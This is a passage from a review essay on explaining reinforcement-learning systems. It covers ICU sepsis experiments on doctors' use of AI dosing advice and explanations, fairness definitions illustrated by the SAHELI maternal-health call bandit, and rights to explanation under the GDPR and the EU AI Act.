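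Some of the negotiators did use the charts as evidence. One gave up a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that few doctors had done so for similar patients. But that is information about other doctors, and it would have been just as useful without an AI. Another went against the advice because the feature chart did not explain why low blood urea should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors. The chart could not have explained this, because it showed only why the patient belonged to a certain state, not why that state called for fluids.

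The study has only 24 decisions for each type of display. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so the higher ratings might partly reflect growing familiarity with the system.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger and better controlled experiment, again based on the AI Clinician. In it, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed exact doses for 16 patients. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: no help, the doses that other doctors had chosen, the AI's suggested doses, and the AI's doses with a feature importance chart.

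The AI's advice moved fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without help, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. Vasopressor doses moved by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses had a slightly smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

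Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation added nothing. The advice alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. The explanation, a list of important features, may have been too basic to help. Or the doctors, who saw one case after another, may have settled early into a habit of using the chart or ignoring it.

Several doctors also commented that the features on the chart made no physiological sense. But people hope such systems will find patterns in large datasets that doctors cannot see. If doctors judge an explanation by whether it fits the physiology they know, explanations will convince them most when the advice is familiar, and they will struggle to tell an accurate explanation of a real discovery from an accurate explanation of an error.

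The result from Nagendran and colleagues is evidence against the idea that feature importance persuades doctors. It leaves open whether explanations make doctors more discerning, because nobody knew which recommendations were good. Suppose explanations made doctors move 20 ml further towards good recommendations and 20 ml less far towards bad ones. If the two were equally common, the average shift would be unchanged, although the decisions would be better.

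### Refusing dangerous doses

Even when the correct treatment is unknown, researchers can test how doctors respond to bad advice by inventing recommendations that are obviously dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, using a mock hospital ward with a mannequin for a patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients, for a total of 228 trials. The physicians chose their doses, saw a recommendation on a screen, and could then revise their choice. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

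The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves rather than taking them from an AI system. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. Following earlier safety research, they defined "unsafe" as an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with 29%. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind, but physicians changed their dose only 5% of the time.

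This is reassuring about extreme errors, but the doctors' refusal of 29% of safe recommendations also matters. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe, doctors who behaved like this would refuse about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, but also 276 of the 950 safe ones. About seven in eight of their refusals would therefore be of safe advice. Some of those refusals might still be sensible, because a safe dose isn't necessarily the best one.

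A doctor who would block a dose may also be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

so a doctor who plans a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and ends up prescribing 0.14 has an influence score of 0.1. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. With so few trials this may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference, but it is a reason not to treat the refusal rate as the whole story.

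We can't tell from the refusal rates whether explanations helped the physicians spot the dangerous doses, because every recommendation came with explanations. The screen always showed four: a written description of how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than those of the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three past patients who had most influenced the agent's training. Like the recommendations, these explanations were made up, though they imitate real types of explanation for RL systems.

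In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked properly. They counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, we would expect doctors to look at them more when the advice is bad.

Physicians fixated on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The difference was significant, and almost all of it came from fixations on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. The researchers describe this as no appreciable difference, although it is a rise of 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen, and they acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect an effect reliably. There is therefore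 no good evidence that the physicians turned to the explanations for help, but also not enough to conclude that they ignored them. The number of fixations on an explanation also did not correlate with how useful the physicians later said it was.

The extreme doses may also have made explanations unnecessary. A specialist doesn't need a list of features to know that a patient with high blood pressure shouldn't get far more vasopressor. An explanation would be most valuable for a moderate error, such as a dose that is plausible in general but wrong for this patient's heart condition. The experiment included no such errors.

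### Improving on poor advice without an explanation

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more realistic errors, involving 228 critical care physicians in the United States. It is by far the largest of these studies, but its AI system was not trained with RL. The researchers corrupted patient records and trained a neural network to reconstruct them, and so it learned which patients are similar. For a new patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases, calculates the share who died under each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest share. To evaluate the system, the researchers borrowed a reward function and weighted importance sampling from RL research. On that measure, its advice beat the original doctors' decisions overall, but it did significantly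 worse in some kinds of complex case than in simpler ones.

The researchers then chose six complex cases. To get a standard for good decisions, they had five experienced specialists rate every possible treatment from 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's output. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if it matched the highest-rated treatment for that case. Each physician received one of three types of advice and also decided one case alone.

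| Type of advice | What it contained | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Treatment | The treatment with the lowest estimated mortality | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | Two or three treatments with low estimated mortality | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | One to three treatments with the highest estimated mortality | 42.9% | 43.2% |
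| None | | 47.1% | |

Most of the gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is not evidence that the advice helped. Physicians working alone made optimal decisions 47.1% of the time, so a physician who ignored a poor recommendation would probably also do much better than 31.8%. The improvement over unaided physicians, which is the more important comparison, was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The only significant difference between conditions was that physicians made better decisions with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid.

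There is some evidence that physicians did more than ignore poor advice. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid and counted how often physicians chose one next to the recommendation, such as the recommended amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of none. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. When it was good, they did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. This resembles the negotiating in the 2023 study. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, which may explain these choices.

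Still, the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. In the same analysis, physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

Nobody in this experiment saw an explanation of why the system favoured a treatment for a particular patient. The single recommendation came only with a general note that it drew on mortality among 100 similar patients. To correct poor advice, physicians had to rely on their own knowledge of sepsis. Of the 158 who left comments, 23 asked for a causal explanation. But a longer display could have drawbacks. The researchers suspect that the single recommendation worked best because it was simple and left physicians free to think about the patient. In the 2023 study, clinicians rated cases as harder when they had the chart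 of alternative treatments than when they had no AI at all.

### The comparison nobody has made

To find out whether explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad, researchers would have to compare doctors who see an explanation with the advice to doctors who see the advice alone. They would also have to include both good and bad recommendations, judged by some agreed standard. None of the sepsis experiments does both.

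| Study | Participants | Source of the advice | Compared advice with and without explanations | Had a standard for good or bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023 | 24 | Retrained AI Clinician | Yes | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | 86 | AI Clinician | Yes | No |
| Festor and colleagues, 2025 | 38 | Written by the researchers | No | Yes, extreme doses |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026 | 228 | System not trained with RL | No | Yes, ratings by five specialists |

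Such an experiment now looks feasible. A specialist panel can set the standard for good advice, although its ratings only substitute for knowing which patients would have survived. Better explanations are also worth testing. The 2023 studies relied mainly on feature importance, and neither tried reward decomposition or a forecast of how the patient would fare under each treatment.

The nearest evidence comes from other fields. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment on a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. They also describe an experiment on a non-medical task, in which explanations made people follow advice more, but poor explanations had as much effect as good ones. In a study of chest X-rays, however, explanations improved the accuracy of people who were not specialists in reading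 X-rays. Perhaps explanations mainly help people who lack the knowledge to check the advice themselves, in which case experienced intensive care doctors are among those with the least to gain.

Accepting or refusing advice may also be the wrong thing to focus on. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues had 25 physicians think aloud about sepsis cases while using several kinds of AI information, such as unusual features of the case or what other doctors had done. The physicians used this information to resolve contradictory signs or think of alternatives, whether or not they agreed with a recommendation. An explanation could therefore be useful because it draws attention to something about the patient, even if it describes the agent poorly.

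Several clinicians in the 2023 think-aloud study said that evidence of better outcomes would help them trust such a system. One mentioned a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and others suggested a randomised trial. Doctors already prescribe many drugs on this basis without fully understanding how the drugs work. US regulators, whose guidance treats systems like the AI Clinician as medical devices, also have an interest in this evidence. But a trial can only test the advice if doctors follow it often enough to change treatment, and many say they won't do that until they have seen trial results. Explanations might make doctors willing to take part in a trial, though so far they have raised doctors' opinion of the advice more than their use of it.

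## Can an explanation show whether a policy treats people fairly?

The doctors in the sepsis experiments could refuse a recommended dose. People who can't refuse an agent's decision may at least want to know whether it was fair to them.

To judge whether a policy treats people fairly, we need a standard of fairness. Most standards come from work on single decisions, and they can mislead when one decision changes the circumstances of the next.

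### Equal steps and unequal results

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to two groups, one with lower credit scores. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. If repaying adds 50 points and defaulting subtracts 100, someone with an 80% chance of repaying gains 20 points on average from a loan, but someone with a 50% chance loses 25. If the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate, it may have to lend to many people in the lower-scoring group who, like the second borrower, lose points on average. The group's average score will then fall.

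Liu and colleagues proved that approving loans at equal rates across groups can raise the disadvantaged group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximised profit would never lower it, but the policy that helps the group most may involve more loans and less profit. Equal approval rates are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating the group's ability to repay.

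Treating groups unequally can also narrow a gap between them. Suppose a health programme sends recorded advice to 200 new mothers, 100 in each of two groups, and none of them is listening. Health workers can make 40 calls a week to encourage them. A call gets 80% of women in group A to listen but 40% in group B, perhaps because many women in group B share a phone. Without another call, 75% of the listeners in A and 50% of those in B are still listening a week later.

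In the first week, the programme calls 20 women in each group, so 16 women in A and 8 in B start listening. In the second week, it can divide its calls in several ways among the women who didn't listen in the first.

| Second-week calls | Weeks of listening in A | Weeks of listening in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to A, none to B | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| 20 to each | 44 | 20 | 64 |
| None to A, 40 to B | 28 | 28 | 56 |

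If the programme splits its calls equally in both weeks, group A gets more than twice the benefit, and the gap grows from 8 listeners in the first week to 16 in the second. To equalise the total benefit, the programme has to give group A no calls in the second week.

### Which of these policies is fair?

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal definition for RL. A learning algorithm is fair if it never prefers an action with a lower long-term reward to one with a higher:

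$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a')$$

Here Q* is the Q-value under the best possible policy, and 𝓛(s, a) is the probability that the algorithm picks action a in situation s. The condition has to hold, with high probability, at every step, including during training, because the people affected by the agent's decisions while it learns should be treated fairly too.

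If the reward is the number of women listening, a second-week call is worth 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Under this definition, the programme may favour A or choose at random but may not favour B, which rules out the only policy in the table that equalises the benefit. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement is minimal. An algorithm can satisfy it by picking group A whenever A is better and tossing a coin whenever B is better, which they call "conditional discrimination".

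Even this minimal requirement can make learning very slow. An algorithm has to choose at random until it is confident which action is better, and Jabbari and colleagues proved that the number of steps it needs can grow exponentially with the number of situations. With two actions and 20 situations, that is on the order of a million steps. They therefore propose a weaker version, which only forbids favouring a substantially worse action.

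A second family of definitions compares groups. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected return to be about the same for each group:

$$|J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)| \le \varepsilon$$

J is a group's expected return under policy π, and ε is the largest gap we will tolerate. With a small ε, only the third policy in the table passes.

Judging fairness by return requires deciding whose return counts. In lending, the agent's reward is the bank's profit, while the applicant cares about getting the loan. The algorithm in *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) maximises the bank's reward on condition that the average benefit to applicants is equal across groups. The paper also proves that sometimes no policy meets this condition, and that when some do, the best of them may have to make some choices at random. Two identical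 applicants could then get different answers, and the true explanation would be that the choice was random.

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) considers two compromises between equality and total benefit. One maximises the outcome of the worst-off group, which again selects the third policy. The other maximises the product of the groups' outcomes. The products are 720, 880 and 784, so it selects the equal split. The loss of total benefit can be smaller than in this example. In a simulated diabetes programme, Killian and colleagues found policies that were three times more balanced across groups and kept 90% of the greatest possible efficiency gains.

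Some researchers want fairness at each step as well as in the long run. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats these as separate requirements, partly because laws may require fairness at every decision. In the example, the programme can't have both equal calls every week and equal benefit overall, so anyone explaining whether it is fair first has to choose between them.

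### Who gets a call from a health worker?

The example is a simplified version of a real system. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months, so health workers phone some of the women to encourage them to stay in the program. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called SAHELI chose whom to call from April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

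SAHELI is a restless bandit. A bandit is a simple form of RL in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options, here the women it could call, and "restless" means that the options change even when the agent leaves them alone. Each week a woman counts as engaged if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward is 1 for each engaged woman and 0 for each of the others. The system then ranks the women by a score called the Whittle index:

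$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\}$$

If the system earned a bonus λ for every week it didn't call a woman, her index would be the smallest bonus that made not calling her as good as calling her. A woman who would listen without a call has a low index, but so does a woman whom a call is unlikely to persuade, like many women in group B.

The system has to predict how a new participant will respond. In *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, Verma, Singh and colleagues (2022) sorted past participants into 20 clusters by how their listening changed without calls. They trained the system to assign new women to a cluster using registration data such as age and income. At the time, about 20,000 women were joining every month and health workers could make 1,000 calls a week. The system skipped anyone who had not listened for six weeks, since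 the phone number might be wrong or the woman might not be pregnant. This is a sensible way to save calls, but it could exclude women who have lost access to a phone.

In a trial with 23,003 women, the system reduced the decline in engagement by 32% compared with making no calls, while calling women in turn reduced it by 5%. But these averages don't show whether the poorest women gained as much as the others.

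The health workers' app shows a list of women to call, the number of attempts so far and information about past calls. *Decisions and Deployment*, which covers the project's full five years, describes no explanation to health workers or mothers of why the system chose a particular woman.

Bandits can also favour people whom ordinary prediction leaves out. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* describes a study by Li and colleagues of 88,666 job applications to a large American firm. Their bandit gave extra credit to applicants whose predicted prospects were uncertain, because interviewing them would provide new information. When the researchers tested it on the firm's records, it more than doubled the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic and also raised the quality of those selected. A model trained by ordinary supervised learning also improved quality but selected far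 fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

A truthful explanation of why the bandit picked a certain applicant might be that it had little data on people like her. She might well find this odd, and it wouldn't tell her whether the system was fair. The evidence on fairness came from counting who was selected.

### Do explanations reveal bias?

Many researchers believe that explanations promote fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes from the literature that explainability strongly supports fairness, and *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined 175 articles that link the two and found that their claims were often vague, lacked an ethical basis or did not match what explanation methods can do.

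Explanations sometimes help. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* describes a study of models that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend. LIME, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, showed that the models relied largely on static variables, meaning facts about a person that do not change. A table of outcomes would not have shown this directly.

Showing that a model is fair is much harder. Researchers often check that a protected trait such as race or sex has low importance, but other inputs can carry the same information. If ARMMAN removed income from SAHELI's data, a woman's education and whether she owns a phone would still be strong indicators of it, yet a chart of important features would show no reliance on income. Deck and colleagues point out that low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes between groups. Using a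 protected trait can even make a decision fairer. For instance, richer students can afford to retake a standardised test, so the same score may mean different things for different groups.

Explanations can also hide bias, and a company may want them to. LIME alters the inputs slightly and measures how the output changes. A dishonest developer can build a model that recognises these artificial inputs and behaves well only on them. Several simple surrogate models may also imitate a policy about equally well, so the developer can publish the one that looks most innocent. Deck and colleagues call such practices "fairwashing". An outside auditor who can only query a system has difficulty detecting them, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations produced with this kind of access cannot reliably certify that a model is fair.

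Even a completely honest explanation can miss unfairness, because unfairness is often a pattern across many decisions. Under the first policy in the table, every second-week call went to a woman in group A because it had an 80% chance of working. This explanation is true of each call and does not mention her group, but it does not show that group A ended up with five times the benefit of group B. Someone has to add up the results by group to discover that, which does not require an explanation method.

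A policy summary made with HIGHLIGHTS could miss a pattern of neglect because HIGHLIGHTS looks for large gaps in Q-value. Here the gap between calling and not calling is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so the summary would mostly show women in group A. The policy neglects the women in group B, for whom the estimated effect of a call is smaller.

Explanations are more useful once someone has found a gap between groups and wants to know why it exists. Chi and colleagues proved that the difference in return between two groups depends on how the groups are rewarded, how the policy acts towards them, and which situations they end up in. An explanation of a single action is mainly about how the policy acts. If the gap arises because one group keeps ending up in worse situations, the policy could treat everyone in the same situation identically, and explanations of its actions would show nothing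 wrong.

### Defending the reward

If SAHELI explained a call by showing that it was expected to produce more listening than a call to anyone else, that would show that the call served the reward. ARMMAN would still have to defend the reward to justify the choice, and the reward can be questioned in at least two ways.

The first question is whether listening is the right thing to reward. Listening is only a means to better health, so Verma and colleagues arranged a telephone survey, which 1,554 respondents completed about three months after the expected date of birth. Mothers whom health workers had called were more likely than similar mothers to report still taking calcium supplements (an average score of 0.31 against 0.24, p = 0.041). The difference for iron was similar but not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.098). The survey, rather than an examination of the policy, provided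 this limited evidence that listening is a suitable reward.

The second is how to weigh one person's benefit against another's. SAHELI's reward counts every engaged woman equally. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an alternative in which designers rank the outcomes from worst to best and give each a weight:

$$\text{welfare} = \sum_i w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}$$

where v↑ lists the outcomes in ascending order. Let the weight be w for the worse-off group in the example and 1 for the better-off one. The three policies then score 12w + 60, 20w + 44 and 28w + 28. If w is below 2 the first policy wins, if it is above 2 the third wins, and at exactly 2 all three score 84. So whether the second-week calls should all go to group A or all to group B depends on whether a week of listening in the worse-off group counts for more than twice as much.

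Inspecting a trained policy cannot settle whether it treats people fairly. A reward decomposition could show how the parts of the reward are weighted, which would help people debate the weights, but someone would still have to justify them.

### Do institutions owe people reasons?

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations, whatever the law provides. She bases this right on an interest she calls "informed self-advocacy". Institutions that we can't easily leave have power over us. To look after our interests, we need to know their rules in advance, so that we can plan, and their reasons for a decision afterwards, so that we can spot mistakes and object. Opaque decisions make both difficult. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is important enough, and the burden of protecting it small enough, to create a right.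 Deck and colleagues also link informed self-advocacy to the information that affected people need.

One objection is that people need a remedy more than an explanation. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that in SAHELI's first trial, any woman could get a call from a health worker by ringing and hanging up. A woman the system had passed over could therefore get the same service without learning about Whittle indices. Explaining the system to everyone would also take up health workers' time, which the programme is short of.

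I think the objection succeeds for SAHELI but doesn't extend to many other cases. The programme gave every woman the same recorded messages, and the remedy was open to all of them. A rejected job applicant usually can't get an interview just by asking. She may be able to appeal, but that is of little use if she doesn't know that the firm has recorded her qualifications wrongly.

The explanation Vredenburgh's argument requires may also be fairly simple. ARMMAN could tell mothers that it calls the women for whom a call seems most likely to make a difference, based on their listening and what they said when they registered. It could also let them check and correct those details. This would help mothers both plan and object, and nobody would have to interpret a neural network to write the explanation.

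### Telling people what to change

Counterfactual explanations are meant to advise a person on how to get a different decision. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that bad advice can waste the person's time and effort, because the suggested change is unrealistic or doesn't produce the promised result.

Sequential decisions make both failures more likely. In the lending model of Wen and colleagues, the bank's estimate of an applicant is like a record of α repaid loans and β defaults. A refusal can add to β, because the applicant may turn to more expensive loans. Suppose the bank lends when α/(α + β) is at least 0.65, and an applicant has α = 6 and β = 4. She appears to need two more repaid loans, but if the refusal raises β to 5, she needs four. An explanation based only on her record at the time of the decision would give her the wrong target.

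When a service is scarce, whether a person gets it also depends on everyone else. SAHELI calls the women with the highest scores, so a woman who raised her score would take another's place. If all the women followed the same advice, there would be no more calls than before. The advice might also be perverse, because if the system gives priority to women who have recently stopped listening, a woman would be most likely to get a call by doing the same.

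Finally, accurate advice can still be unfair. One group may have to do much more than another to change a decision. Deck and colleagues cite work showing that explanation methods can conceal this difference. An applicant can't detect the difference from her own advice, because she doesn't know what the bank told anyone else.

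## Which laws entitle a person to an explanation, and do they reach RL systems?

People may have good moral grounds for wanting an explanation, but they need a legal right to insist on one. The laws below cover automated decisions or AI in general rather than RL specifically, so whether they apply to an RL agent depends on what it decides, whose data it uses and how much a human is involved in the result.

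### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

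Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask an organisation whether it makes decisions of this kind about them. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. It normally has a month to reply.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are not binding, though they help courts interpret a law. In 2017 the researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore created no right to have an individual decision explained, and that a general description of how the system works would be enough. Others replied that a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the grounds for it. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance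 of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) reports that opinion had shifted towards the second view by 2024.

### A refused phone contract

The EU's highest court settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency's explanation was not enough, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

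A second Austrian court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With those scores, CK could have checked whether the explanation was true.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result in their case. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision.

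Handing over an algorithm fails this test, and so does describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company therefore can't pass it by publishing every parameter of an RL agent's policy network, which wouldn't help the person affected understand the decision. The Court also held that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain, so a company can't defend itself by saying that nobody can read the network. If it has no other way to explain the policy, it probably can't lawfully use the policy for decisions of this kind.

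The Court suggested that in CK's case it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. A company can often produce one without interpreting the network, by rerunning the policy on altered inputs. Explaining the decision through a surrogate policy is riskier, because the surrogate may not reflect the principles "actually applied".

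The Court did not adopt the expert's list, so people in CK's position may be unable to check an explanation for themselves. But a company that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit this. Independent access by a court or authority is important because, as Baer and colleagues found, people's sense of understanding falls only modestly when an explanation is partly wrong.

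The right still leaves out many RL systems, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court widened this category in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As AlgoSoc explains, an automated step now counts as a decision if it plays a determining role in the final outcome. This helps people whose bank follows a score almost automatically, but not a patient whose doctor considers the AI Clinician's advice and then chooses a different dose. The processing must also involve personal data, which excludes an agent that times traffic lights from counts of passing cars.

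These provisions could change because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which the European Parliament was still considering in August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

### The explicit right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The current text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer (the organisation using the AI system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

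The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part, and it doesn't require personal data. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body whose algorithm flags people suspected of fraud for officials to investigate. The GDPR right would usually not apply to these people, but Article 86 might. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

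Article 86 may also require less of the explanation. Suppose an employer uses the kind of bandit described earlier to choose applicants for interview. The employer might satisfy Article 86 by telling a rejected applicant that the system ranked all the candidates, that a recruiter interviewed the top 20, and that she came 35th mainly because she lacked a qualification. Someone would have to examine the bandit to find out that the missing qualification was the main reason, but the employer would not have to explain how the bandit learned to value it.

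Providers, the companies that develop or sell AI systems, can also take a system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and, for example, only performs a narrow procedural task. Kowalski notes that providers make this assessment themselves. They cannot use the exception for systems that profile people, so the rules should still cover most RL systems that make decisions about individuals.

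### Traffic lights, power cuts and medical devices

Article 86 excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Researchers have proposed RL for many of these tasks, including timing traffic lights and balancing power grids, so the exclusion looks like a serious gap.

The exclusion has less effect than it seems to. Article 86 doesn't apply to an agent that times traffic lights, whether because the agent is a safety component and therefore excluded, or because it isn't one and point 2 doesn't make it high-risk. Even without the exclusion, motorists would rarely have a claim, because a red light is hardly a decision about a particular person with effects comparable to those of a refused loan.

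The exclusion matters more when an agent singles people out. An electricity company's agent might respond to a shortage by cutting off selected homes, including one where someone depends on a dialysis machine. Because a fault in the agent could endanger health, it would be a safety component. The household therefore could not use Article 86 to ask why the agent chose their home. They might still have a right to an explanation under the GDPR if the agent made the decision without human involvement and used data from their smart meter. If it used only totals for each street, they would have neither right.

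In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience no longer qualifies, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety still does.

Kowalski describes two examples from the Commission's draft guidelines, which concern products but apply the same definition. Software that optimises combustion in household gas appliances is a safety component because a malfunction could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning, but software that optimises heating schedules is not, because the worst outcomes are discomfort and higher bills. Whether an agent that controls traffic lights is a safety component may depend on the other equipment, since a faulty agent might cause little more than queues if separate hardware prevents conflicting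 green lights.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that companies could present systems with serious effects as mere optimisation tools. This is a reasonable worry about RL agents, since they are built to optimise. Avoiding the safety label for an infrastructure agent would let a company escape duties such as keeping logs and providing for human oversight. It would not change anyone's right to an explanation, because Article 86 already excludes such agents.

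A bigger gap is that Article 86 doesn't mention Annex I, so it leaves out AI systems that are high-risk because they are part of products covered by the safety laws in that annex. The excluded systems include those in self-driving cars and most medical devices, even though a crash or a wrong dose harms an identifiable person.

| RL system | Who might ask | Right under the GDPR? | Right under Article 86, once it has effect? |
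|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit that selects job applicants | Rejected applicant | Yes, if its output largely settles the decision | Yes, where the GDPR right does not apply |
| Agent that assigns trips to drivers | Driver | Probably | Possibly, if it uses drivers' behaviour or personal traits |
| Agent that times traffic lights | Motorist | No, if it uses no personal data | No |
| Agent that cuts off electricity to homes | Household | Possibly, if it uses their meter data | No |
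| Sepsis dosing system | Patient | Usually not, because a doctor decides | No |
| Self-driving car | Injured pedestrian | Unlikely | No |

### Does Article 86 have any effect yet?

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum. That includes Article 86, in Chapter IX. But the Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products. Section 1 contains Article 6, the rule that determines which systems are high-risk.

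In slides for an *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the Commission concluded that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect, because no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The slides discussed the Commission's original proposal, but the final law postponed the same sections. The Commission's view does not bind the courts, and a claimant could argue that Annex III is enough to identify the systems Article 86 covers. That argument would be hard to win, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed. A person rejected for a job by an AI system in December 2026 would almost certainly have to rely on the GDPR.

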